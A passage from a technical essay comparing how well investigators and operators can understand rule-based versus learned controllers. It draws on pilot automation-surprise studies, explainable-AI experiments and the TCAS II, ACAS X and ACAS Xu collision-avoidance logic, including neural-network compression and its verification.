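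An investigator of written code can also run into chance, which determined when the two processes at FirstEnergy collided. But the flaw that allowed the collision was a mistake, because the code differed from what its programmers wanted. In the network, an investigator can call the reward or the choice of training situations a mistake, but not an individual weight.

The experiment doesn't make the repair safe either, because retraining can change how the network behaves in unrelated situations. The engineers could instead put rule 4 back on the PLC to override the network when the level is low. Waymo's change of priorities and most of the changes that Uber described also appear to work around a learned part instead of correcting it. Such repairs are easy to check, but they protect only against dangers that somebody has already thought of.

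### Records for the next investigation

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European aviation regulator EASA asks developers in its guidance to provide for data recording, so that people can monitor whether an AI system is being used safely, continue to assess its safety, and investigate accidents and incidents. Records of how developers produced each version of a model can also help engineers and auditors trace an anomaly to its root cause. In the tank example, the investigator could learn from these records which simulator and reward the designers had used, and then repeat their training runs.

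For the tank, the log should contain the four inputs exactly as the network received them, its output, the version of the weights, and the command that the PLC sent to the pump. Without the command, an investigator couldn't tell whether the network or a rule had stopped the pump. Recording ten four-byte numbers every five minutes takes about 4 megabytes a year, so a plant has little excuse for not keeping such a log. A driverless car with cameras and lasers produces far more data.

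Investigators also need someone who can run the replay. In Tempe, Uber supplied the playback and tested its own new software. Waymo itself wrote the recall notices describing its faults. NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to Toyota's code, but no record of what it had done in any crash. A waterworks could avoid both problems by storing a copy of the network and the program around it whenever it installs a new version, and by ensuring that the supplier's contract lets an outside investigator run the stored copies.

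## What operators in the control room can know

An operator on shift may have only minutes to decide whether to let a pump keep running, while an accident investigator can spend weeks examining a controller. The operator relies on her screens, the operating manual, her training and what she has seen the plant do before, and she seldom reads code.

From these she forms a mental model of the controller, a picture of how it works that lets her anticipate what it will do. Mussi and colleagues point out that people have to keep updating such a model from experience. A gap in the model can lead to an automation surprise, in which automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. For example, an operator who believes that every refill ends at 80% would be surprised if a brief sensor glitch cancelled the rest of a refill. Most surprises only create extra work,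 but Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* notes that some have caused major airline accidents.

### Surprises in the cockpit

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from airline pilots using automation whose logic people wrote. A flight management system flies an aircraft along a route that the pilots enter. It has many modes, which are named ways of controlling things like speed or climb. Pilots choose modes, but the system also changes them by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. In 1989 the researcher Earl Wiener reported that pilots in such cockpits most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next.

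In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and asked questions during quiet periods.

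Fewer than six of the pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse on unusual situations:

| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out a necessary step |
| Predict the two main mode displays during take-off | 5 of 20 named both |
| Explain how to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
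| Give the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 knew it |

The missing step in the aborted take-off was to disconnect the autothrottle, which sets engine power. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle would push the levers forward again after the pilot had pulled them back. Four pilots remembered the step, but one of them thought of it as standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

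These were mostly answers to questions, and a pilot in a real cockpit might notice the levers moving and hold them back. But the researchers also simulated the loss of the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The beam's indicator disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

Sarter and Woods blame a combination of weak feedback from the displays and gaps in the pilots' mental models. Some pilots could recite a fact about the system but not use it when they needed it. Pilots also get few chances in service to discover what they have misunderstood, because the situations that would reveal it are rare.

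In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995), Johnson and Pritchett tested whether pilots would notice a wrong mode. During one simulated approach, an experimenter secretly selected a mode that made the aircraft descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to notice this before the aircraft was well below its intended path. Sarter and Woods later ran full simulated flights on the more heavily automated Airbus A320, and mode errors and surprises still occurred.

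An experiment with twenty pilots on one type of aircraft can't show how often operators misunderstand other systems, and comparable experiments on the ordinary automation in plant control rooms are scarce. But the operators at FirstEnergy in 2003 had a similar problem to the pilots who missed the vanished indicator, because nothing on their screens showed that the alarms had stopped working.

### The same screens on Monday

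Suppose the water works replaces the six rules with the network and leaves the control room as it was. The night-shift operator sees the same level, pump speed and alarms as before. She had never read the PLC program, and she can't read the network's weights. On this argument, both controllers are black boxes to her, so the replacement changes nothing for her.

Decision Research's account of what pilots need supports part of this. Pilots don't have to know the underlying engineering, but they must know where the automation gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are. The water works could list the network's inputs, its output and the goals in its reward on one page. But Decision Research warns that this knowledge is only a framework, and that the operator must also work out what the automation is doing at the moment.

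The FAA takes a similar position in its roadmap. It wants engineers and regulators to treat problems between people and automation as human-factors and automation issues, not AI issues, unless AI brings risks that other automation might not have. Aviation already has decades of experience designing displays and training pilots, and most of the mistakes in the simulator studies would be just as dangerous if the autopilot were a neural network.

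The exception could matter a great deal. According to the same roadmap, pilots need a solid understanding of the automation's "modes, operation, and malfunction". It also warns that engineers analysing how a system can fail may be unable to identify the abnormal behaviour of an AI component. Instructors can't teach pilots to recognise a malfunction that nobody has identified. Written software has the same weakness to some extent. Nobody had identified the timing fault at FirstEnergy beforehand, but engineers can at least search written logic for conditions that its programmers overlooked.

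### Modes and habits

A control-room display could show the state of the six rules in a few words, such as "filling", "waiting for 40%" or "motor resting, 4 minutes left". An operator could learn these modes, and what ends each one, in an afternoon. The network has no such modes. It might move the pump from 37% to 41% and then to 33%, and nobody could name what it was doing at each point without first finding a pattern in its behaviour.

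Named modes also have a drawback, however, as the pilots' mistakes show. If an autopilot has three subsystems with five modes each, pilots may have to keep track of 5³ = 125 combinations. A network that always works in the same way can't be in the wrong mode. The water works would still need to tell the operator whether the network or the backup rules were in control, but the operator would have only those two states to track.

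Designers can also have automation choose among strategies that operators know. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes software that chooses from a ranked library of strategies when two aircraft are in conflict. An air traffic controller can replay each conflict step by step and see which strategy the software chose and how it changed the plan. The detailed displays are for review after an exercise, when people have time to study them. A learned controller could choose from such a library too, although a strategy's name wouldn't explain why the network selected it.

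Operators also learn by watching. After a few days at the tank, the operator would know that the pump starts near 40% and stops near 80%, even if nobody had told her. The network may behave just as regularly on ordinary days, but its behaviour depends on four inputs, so she would need to see many more combinations of them before she could predict it.

An operator learns little about rare events from watching either a rule-based or a learned controller. If a situation arises once a year and five crews share the shifts equally, she has a one-in-five chance of being on duty for it. Over five years, her chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If engineers retrain the network every year, she has only a one-in-five chance with each version, and what she saw of an old version may not apply to the new one. Engineers could tell her about an edit to a rule in a notice, but they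 would have to compare two versions of the network before they could write an equally useful notice about retraining.

Experience helped the pilots with common tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But many of the experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge of unusual situations.

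### Two agents watched by air traffic controllers

The closest thing to a comparison of controllers comes from a British research project that develops software for air traffic control. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system currently makes air traffic controllers' decisions for them, and describes two experimental agents that direct simulated aircraft. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers based on expert interviews and training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and flight levels, and repeatedly adjusts them in search of safe and efficient plans. Neither agent is learned, but Falcon resembles a learned controller because nobody wrote down what it should do in each situation.

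In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to watch both agents and comment aloud. For each aircraft, a display marked the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with it. Falcon's display also showed its complete plans. The controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret. They appreciated Falcon's plans, but one said of the display that "it is a lot to interpret".

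The controllers still couldn't understand why Hawk kept steering one aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. In another case, they could diagnose its mistake. Hawk had marked an aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the faster one was gaining at only 12 knots, which the controllers considered negligible. They could tell because the display showed which aircraft Hawk was taking into account, and they knew how they would have handled the traffic themselves.

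These results are preliminary, and the two agents differed in what they displayed as well as in how they made decisions. Falcon might have been easier to follow if its display had shown one plan at a time. The researchers also did not measure how well the controllers could predict either agent's next instruction. But the sessions suggest that experts judge automation largely by comparing it with good professional practice. This supports the concern at Darmstadt that operators may resist a learned controller that works well in an unfamiliar way.

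### Warnings and phone calls

Rule 1 warns the operator when the level reading is impossible. The network gives no such warning unless someone adds one, because it will calculate a pump speed from any four numbers. If the electricity price were negative, for example, its output would look as precise as usual.

Engineers can easily add an alarm for inputs outside the range in the training data. Unusual combinations are harder to catch. For example, a level of 45% and an outflow close to zero might both be common in the training data but never occur together when the price is high. Separate limits on each input would miss that combination. Engineers could compare each new situation with its nearest neighbours in the training data, but they would have to choose how large a difference triggers an alarm. If the threshold is too low, operators get frequent false alarms and may start to ignore them.

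*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a different check, used in an advice system for a simulated chemical plant. A diagram of causes and probabilities, built with help from experts, identified the fault, selected a procedure and gave a range for the correct setting. A network trained by reinforcement learning then calculated an exact value. The operator saw that value only if it fell within the range, and otherwise saw the range alone. This check catches large disagreements between the diagram and the network, but not cases where both are wrong in the same way.

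Rule-based systems don't always give warnings either. Rule 1, for example, doesn't detect a stuck sensor. But an engineer who writes rules has to decide what to do in each case she thinks of, and can add an alarm for the doubtful ones. Training produces outputs for all cases without anyone having to think about which are doubtful.

If the display doesn't help, the operator may phone an engineer. With the six rules, the engineer can check the log and answer that the pump is resting to protect its motor and will be available in four minutes. With the network, she can rerun the last decision with different inputs and answer that the pump would speed up if the price were below 30 cents. Both answers could help the operator decide what to do. But the engineer can't look up whether anyone intended the network to respond so strongly to the price, so she may not know whether to recommend taking over.

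Many plants would fail this test with their current rules, because the engineer on call inherited the program without its documentation. Searching thousands of diagrams may also take her longer than replaying one decision by a small network, unless only the supplier can run the replay and it has no staff available at night.

### Diagnosis and trust

Explanations are an obvious remedy for the opacity of learned controllers. A good explanation should help an operator find out what has gone wrong. But an explanation could also just make her trust the controller more, which would be harmful if the controller were wrong.

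Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested one kind of explanation on 70 people recruited online. The participants watched a learned agent try to make coffee in a simple video game. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed. Its training had not included such changes.

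All participants saw a video and four snapshots of each attempt. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the surroundings would have had to look for the agent to choose the right action. The equivalent for the tank would be to show the operator the same evening with an electricity price low enough for the network to have run the pump. Participants then had to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

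The people who saw the pictures understood the agent significantly better and reported more trust, more satisfaction and less mental effort. So the explanations improved diagnosis as well as trust, at least for non-experts and for faults that a picture of the surroundings could reveal. The rise in trust is a little worrying, because the agent had failed in all four scenarios. Participants may have trusted it more because they now understood its limits, or because they liked the explanations.

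An experiment has to include both good and bad advice to distinguish greater trust from better judgment. Suppose operators without explanations accept 80% of a system's good advice and 30% of its bad advice. With explanations, they accept 90% and 60%. They trust the system more, but the difference between the two rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 30, so they have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

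Abbas and colleagues used a setting closer to a real control room. They tested the advice system as a whole, not its explanations. Their 47 participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control failed and they had to adjust a nitrogen flow by hand. Everyone had procedures on screen, and about half also had the advice system.

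The group with advice responded faster, made more accurate adjustments and reported a lower workload. But the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, and the group without advice did better on a measure of overall performance. The group with advice also scored lower on situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in the plant, yet the paper's abstract reports that the system increased it. Eye tracking showed that people with advice concentrated more on the suggestions than on the procedures. They may have been following instructions quickly without learning much about the fault.

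Participants who rated the advice as easier to understand tended to have better situational awareness. Clear explanations may improve awareness, or participants who already understood the plant may have found the advice easier to follow. Participants who trusted the system more tended to react faster, which is useful only when the advice is right.

Mussi and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations did not automatically lead to better decisions. They also argue that operators can't verify an explanation of an AI system's limits and have to trust it "blindly". They would rather let operators find those limits by exploring the system. The water works could install a copy of the tank's network on a training computer. The operator would set a level, an outflow, a pump speed and a price, guess what the pump would do, then see what it did. She could try a burst main or a negative price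 without risk to the town. Such training would work equally well for the six rules, and the pilots might have learned from it what their autothrottle does at 40 knots.

### A comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to have compared how well operators understand a rule-based and a learned controller for the same plant, perhaps partly because few operators use learned systems. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in the control rooms of transmission grids as "still in its infancy". One of the first such tools, GridOptions, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the decision to them.

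A fair comparison would need a simulated plant and two controllers, one rule-based and one learned, that perform about equally well. The rule-based one should be as large and as patched as the programs in real plants, since a short, tidy set of rules would give it an unfair advantage. Working operators would get the same hours of training on each controller and see the same basic display. Half would start with the rule-based controller and half with the learned one. The researchers would pause the simulation at intervals and ask the operators what the controller would do next. They would also introduce faults, some in the controller and some in the plant, and record how long the operators took to notice, whether they found the cause and whether they took over when they should have.

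Suppose each operator made only one prediction, and 85% predicted one controller correctly while 70% predicted the other correctly. Researchers would need about 120 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if each operator made dozens of predictions, as long as the analysis accounted for differences in operators' skill.

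The experiment should test explanations separately by giving them to some operators for both controllers. Otherwise, a good display for one controller could be mistaken for an advantage of rules or of learning, as may have happened with Hawk and Falcon. The engineers should then edit the rules and retrain the network, and the researchers should test the same operators again a few weeks later. Operators may be able to learn how a network behaves as well as they learn how a program behaves, but they may have to relearn more after each update.

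## Collision avoidance built as rules, as a table and as a neural network

Collision avoidance systems are meant to keep two aircraft apart in the last minute before a possible collision, after air traffic control has failed to separate them. Engineers and researchers have built the decision logic for this task in several forms. TCAS II, which large airliners must carry, uses rules written by people. Its designated successor, ACAS X, uses a table calculated by computer. For the drone version of ACAS X, researchers have replaced the table with neural networks and, more recently, with a large diagram of yes-or-no questions. On airliners, these systems advise pilots instead of moving the control surfaces, but they map measurements to actions as a controller does.

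### Rules that few people understand

TCAS II first estimates how soon the two aircraft will be closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Aircraft that are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds left. If the time is below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, and the aircraft would pass too close vertically, TCAS works out what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended. It assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of *g*. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough.

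This outline is simple, but the full logic also has to deal with sensor noise, slow pilots, several intruders and advice that turns out to be wrong. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, wrote in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* that the logic contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". Rosenkrans (2014) reports in *ACAS X* that Michael Castle, an FAA contractor, told a 2014 safety conference that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode", the program text that specifies the logic.

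These critics were working on the replacement, so they had a reason to emphasise the faults of the old system. But Chludzinski (1999) described the same difficulty before ACAS X existed, in *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7*. Version 7 made more than 300 changes, some to surveillance and displays, and Chludzinski reported that a fix for one type of encounter often made the logic perform worse in others. One change allowed TCAS to reverse its advice, for instance from climb to descend, when both aircraft carried the system. In simulation, a draft of the new logic sometimes reversed its advice repeatedly, and most of these encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. The developers then limited it to one reversal per encounter.

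Testing could partly make up for the difficulty of reading the rules. Chludzinski examined about two million simulated encounters, plotted every near collision that remained and sorted them into 17 groups. She judged all of these either unlikely in real airspace or impossible for any such system to prevent. Version 7 resolved at least 27 of 30 typical encounters in which its predecessor had failed.

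But the tests could not cover everything that pilots might do. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. If TCAS had reversed its advice to the second crew, the aircraft could have avoided each other. Engineers later changed the logic for this situation. When they tried to correct another part, the change had unexpected effects elsewhere. Hidden dependence of the same kind makes large plant programs hard to explain part by part.

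The rules do have one advantage in that a reader can find and check their assumptions. Kochenderfer and colleagues cite monitoring data from the Boston area in which only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63% manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% went the opposite way, some of them probably because they could see the other aircraft.

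### Calculating a table from costs

The designers of ACAS X model how the two aircraft might move, including how pilots might respond, and set a penalty for each outcome they want to avoid. They don't write rules about when to climb. In the weights that Castle presented, the penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.01 for an alert, and there is a reward of 0.0001 for telling the pilot that the conflict is over. An alert is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point.

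A method called dynamic programming then calculates the cost of every action in every situation:

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in situation s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and J(s′) is the cost of the best action in s′. The computer starts at the moment of the possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards.

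Suppose that one second before that moment, the aircraft have a 30% chance of a near collision if the pilot does nothing and a 5% chance if the pilot is told to climb. Doing nothing costs 0.30, and climbing costs 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. The table stores both numbers, and 0.06 becomes the cost of being in that situation. Now go back another second, to a situation that leads there half the time and otherwise to safety. Waiting costs 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. If an immediate climb would leave a 3% risk, it costs 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04, so the best action is to wait. (Real pilots need longer than a second to respond, which the model has to include.)

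A delay of this kind surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, plotted the best action for a simplified version of the problem and found a notch in the alerting region. When the intruder is at nearly the same altitude, waiting to see whether it ends up above or below can be better than giving advice that might soon need reversing. Nobody had written a rule for this delay, but the engineers could explain it once they saw the plot.

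Once a second in flight, ACAS X estimates the situation and looks up the cost of each possible action in the table. In Castle's example, not alerting has a cost of 0.8 and levelling off has a cost of 0.1, so the system tells the pilot to level off. When the sensor data leave the situation uncertain, the system averages the costs over the situations the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probability. If there were a 75% chance of the situation in Castle's example and a 25% chance of a harmless one, in which not alerting has no cost and levelling off has a cost of 0.01, the average cost would be 0.6 for not alerting and about 0.08 for levelling off.

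Some of the logic is outside the table. The system adds some costs during flight, and a separate rule prevents it from issuing advice below a certain altitude.

The 2012 version of the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In simulations, the table reduced the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. On approaches to parallel runways, however, it gave 38% more alerts, because the designers hadn't included such approaches in the model. They could explain the fault without reading the table, since they knew what they had left out.

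In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues accepted that reading the table "would not provide much insight" into how the system reached a decision, whereas an engineer could get some understanding from the TCAS pseudocode. They argued that the specification of how the table was made would supply the rationale. That is true of the table as a whole, but an engineer who asks why one entry is 0.1 can only repeat the calculation, because nobody chose that number.

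People can still check the table without reading it. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) derived formulas for when each piece of advice is safe, assuming the intruder flies straight and the pilot follows the advice. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover and compared them with the advice at every grid point of the table for airliners. Some parts of the table were provably safe, but in others they found situations where following the advice could lead to a near collision. Not all of these were real dangers, because ACAS X might strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. The researchers gave their results to the development team, and the formulas can be reused to check any later table.

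### Whether this counts as machine learning

The FAA says in its roadmap that ACAS X replaced the older design with "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". The description is reasonable in that a computer, not a person, worked out what to do in each situation, and designers can estimate the model's probabilities from recorded flights. The problem also has the same form as a reinforcement learning problem, with states, actions and a number to optimise.

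But dynamic programming calculates the best policy for a model the designers already have, rather than adjusting weights to fit examples or learning by trial and error. This makes ACAS X a borderline case of a learned controller, like the wastewater aeration system that computes its policy from a mathematical model.

Changing the cost of an alert from 0.01 to 0.02 can change entries anywhere in the table, just as retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere. But unlike network training, the calculation doesn't need a random starting point, so an engineer who repeats it with the same model, costs and grid should get the same table. She can also explain each entry as the expected cost of one action in one situation, while a network's weights usually have no such meaning.

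### Forty-five networks for drones

ACAS Xu, the drone version, can also tell an aircraft to turn. Its horizontal logic chooses between five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There is a separate table for each of the five options that the system might have chosen a second earlier. Each table covers 10 values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 headings, and 12 speeds for each aircraft:

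10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 situations

Each table takes up 944 megabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore trained neural networks to reproduce an earlier table. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous options. In the version other researchers have studied most, each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs. This gives it 13,305 weights, about three times as many as the tank network. All 45 networks together have about 600,000 weights.

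A network can approximate the table's scores well and still give the wrong advice. For example, the table might score a left turn at 0.11 and a right turn at 0.10, with the higher score winning. If the network gives 0.10 and 0.11, both errors are small but the aircraft turns the other way. A single large network trained with an ordinary measure of error matched the table's turning advice in only 72% to 74% of cases. When Julian and colleagues penalised errors more heavily if they could change which option won, the figure rose to 90% to 94%.

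They then ran the final set of 45 networks through 10 million simulated encounters, and on average the networks performed about as well as the table. The probability of a near collision was about 145 in a million with the networks and 147 in a million with the table, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The networks reversed their advice slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters instead of 2.7%.

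Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, instead compared the networks' individual decisions with those in the tables. They tested five of the 45 networks, one for each table. The networks' output matched the table's in 92% to 99% of situations where the table gave no alert, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it gave a turn.

Because most situations need no alert, an overall score can hide poor agreement in the situations that do, as with the decision tree that disagreed with the tank network during every fire. The first network had 97.8% agreement in situations that needed no alert and 57.4% in the others. If 95% of situations needed no alert, it would score almost 96% overall.

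The networks may be a better approximation than these figures indicate. Julian and colleagues trained theirs on a table with 120 million grid points in total, whereas the five tables that Boniol and colleagues used have about 450 million, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tables. Choosing a strong left turn instead of a weak one also counts as a disagreement, although both might avoid the intruder. But a developer who wanted to replace the newer tables with these networks would have to explain each kind of disagreement, and good average performance in simulation wouldn't explain them.

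### An exact diagram that is still hard to read

Boniol and colleagues also shrank the tables, without changing any of their advice, by converting each one into a binary decision diagram. This is like a decision tree, except that branches with identical continuations merge. They encoded the six measurements in each situation as 30 bits. For each of four options, the diagram tests these bits one at a time until it is clear whether the option applies. If none of the four applies, the advice is the fifth option.

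Software reduced the diagram for the table used after a strong right turn from 902,180 nodes to 483,638 by reordering the questions so that more branches could merge. The program for all five diagrams is about 1.5 million lines long, but each compiled diagram takes up less than 3 megabytes. Boniol and colleagues checked the program against every entry in the tables.

To trace a single decision, an engineer would have to follow at most 30 answers for each option, but she would find most of the questions strange. The researchers used a numbering scheme in which neighbouring values differ by only one bit, because this lets more branches merge. In the usual version of this scheme, one bit shows whether the distance is in the upper part of the grid, which is easy to understand. Another shows whether the distance's position on the grid is one or two steps above a multiple of four. No pilot or engineer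 thinks about distance this way, so the diagram is readable only in the sense that the million-branch tank tree was.

Even so, its structure suggested to the researchers that the time until loss of vertical separation affects the advice less than the other measurements, because the software had put the questions about that time near the end. Splitting the networks by time, as Julian and colleagues had done, may therefore not have been the best choice.

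The diagrams also make it easy to test general statements about the advice. An engineer combines the diagram with a statement's conditions and the opposite of its conclusion, then checks whether any situation fits all three. For example, the researchers proved that none of the five tables calls for a turn when a slower intruder is directly behind the drone, at the distances they specified.

They also checked ten older statements that Katz and colleagues had proved for some of the neural networks in 2017, using a program called Reluplex. Four of the ten were false for at least one of the tables, and the researchers confirmed this by looking up the advice in the tables. One of the statements that held for every table says roughly that the drone must turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

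The four failures could mean that the table gives bad advice in those situations, or that whoever wrote the statements overlooked a good reason for that advice. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the statements should define correct behaviour. In ordinary avionics software, a trace to a stated intention is meant to settle that question, but here the costs, the table and the statements could each be read as what people wanted.

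### Collisions in ideal conditions

Statements like these concern one decision at a time. A series of individually reasonable decisions could still steer a drone into an intruder, just as a series of reasonable pump speeds could empty a tank. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested the 45 networks together with a model of how the aircraft move. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every command immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

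They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid, started from more than a million groups of near collisions, and worked backwards to see whether any could have begun with the aircraft far apart. The search usually found such a case in less than a minute, and the near collision also happened when they replayed the encounter without rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the way of an intruder catching up from behind when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

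In another case, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the drone, so its bearing jumped from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as inputs at opposite ends of the scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, the failure is easy to explain and perhaps to fix, even though nobody can read the weights.

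Random testing would have missed many such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, and an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a near collision. The drone flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of these near collisions, but the backward search found one at 882.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots) and the intruder flies at any speed within the system's range. They also proved it safe for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. But they found another near collision when the drone flew slightly slower than 1,000 feet per second and the intruder could fly at any speed.

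Their paper doesn't report how the original table did in the same encounters, so we can't tell from it how many of the failures came from compressing the table. In one failure, a slow drone began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within the system's range, but it was already too late. A perfect copy of the table might have failed there too, since the range was part of the design. The bearing failure looks more like a problem with the network.

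### Storing the network's mistakes

Another way to make a network match its table exactly is to store corrections for all its mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified, open-source stand-ins for ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They trained networks on the complete tables, ran them on every grid point, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system checks the stored answers first and runs the network only if the situation isn't among them.

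| | Turning version | Climbing version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in all | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point no matter how bad the network is, although a worse network makes the list longer. Real measurements usually fall between grid points, though, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. The guarantee covers only the advice given after rounding, so it doesn't show that the rounding was harmless.

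It also covers only agreement with the table, so if the table gives dangerous advice somewhere, the safety net will reproduce it. The list of corrections shows where the network was wrong but not why, so it doesn't make the network easier to understand.

The turning version fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, which removes two measurements the real system uses. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full drone system would have about 1.2 billion points in each part, compared with 53,792 in theirs. They warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a real system.

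### Where intent, readability and exactness go

The versions lose these three properties at different steps:

| Version | Reason for each part | What a person can read | Exactness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS II rules | Originally, but some reasons are lost | All of it in principle, though few people understand it | The rules define the behaviour |
| ACAS X table | None for single entries, but people chose the model and costs | Single entries, and patterns in plots | The table defines the advice |
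| Neural networks | None for single weights | Very little | Approximate |
| Decision diagram | None for single nodes | One decision at a time, in odd terms | Exact advice, but without the costs |
| Network with safety net | None for single weights | Very little, apart from the corrections | Exact at grid points |

Replacing the rules with a table removes the line-by-line intent and most of the readability, before anyone trains a network. The loss of readability is smaller than it would be for a short set of rules, because TCAS was already harder to read. The neural networks then no longer match the table exactly, and their individual numbers are harder to interpret, because a table entry is an expected cost but a network weight has no set meaning on its own.

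Researchers have restored exactness in two ways, but neither restores the reasons for individual parts. The diagram comes closer to restoring readability because an engineer can follow one decision through it. It also weakens the case for using a network to save memory, since Boniol and colleagues report that a network with a safety net takes 65 megabytes or more per table. However, the diagram omits the costs, which ACAS Xu needs to compare the dangers from several intruders. A network can approximate those costs. For a single intruder, choosing the network would mean accepting opacity that the designers could avoid.

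### How far one case goes

It is unclear how widely aircraft use ACAS X. Standards bodies published the requirements for the airliner version in October 2018 and for the drone version in December 2020, but a published standard doesn't show how many aircraft carry the equipment. Boniol and colleagues describe the drone tables as certified and in operational use, whereas Christensen and colleagues, writing in 2026, still call ACAS X a future system. The neural networks are research versions, so their failures are not failures of a system in service.

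Collision avoidance is also an unusually favorable case for this comparison. It depends on a handful of measurements, everyone agrees on what counts as a near collision, and engineers had decades of radar data for building and testing their models. Engineers couldn't calculate a complete table for a chemical plant with hundreds of sensors, and an operator may disagree with the designer about what the plant should be doing.

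Most importantly, the drone networks are copies of an existing table, so researchers can count a network's mistakes by comparing it with the right answer at every grid point. A network trained by reward to run a purification tower has no such table behind it. Its owners can test whether it keeps the tower level steady, but they can't measure whether it agrees with the correct policy in 57% or 99% of situations. They also can't build a safety net for it, because they wouldn't know which corrections to store.
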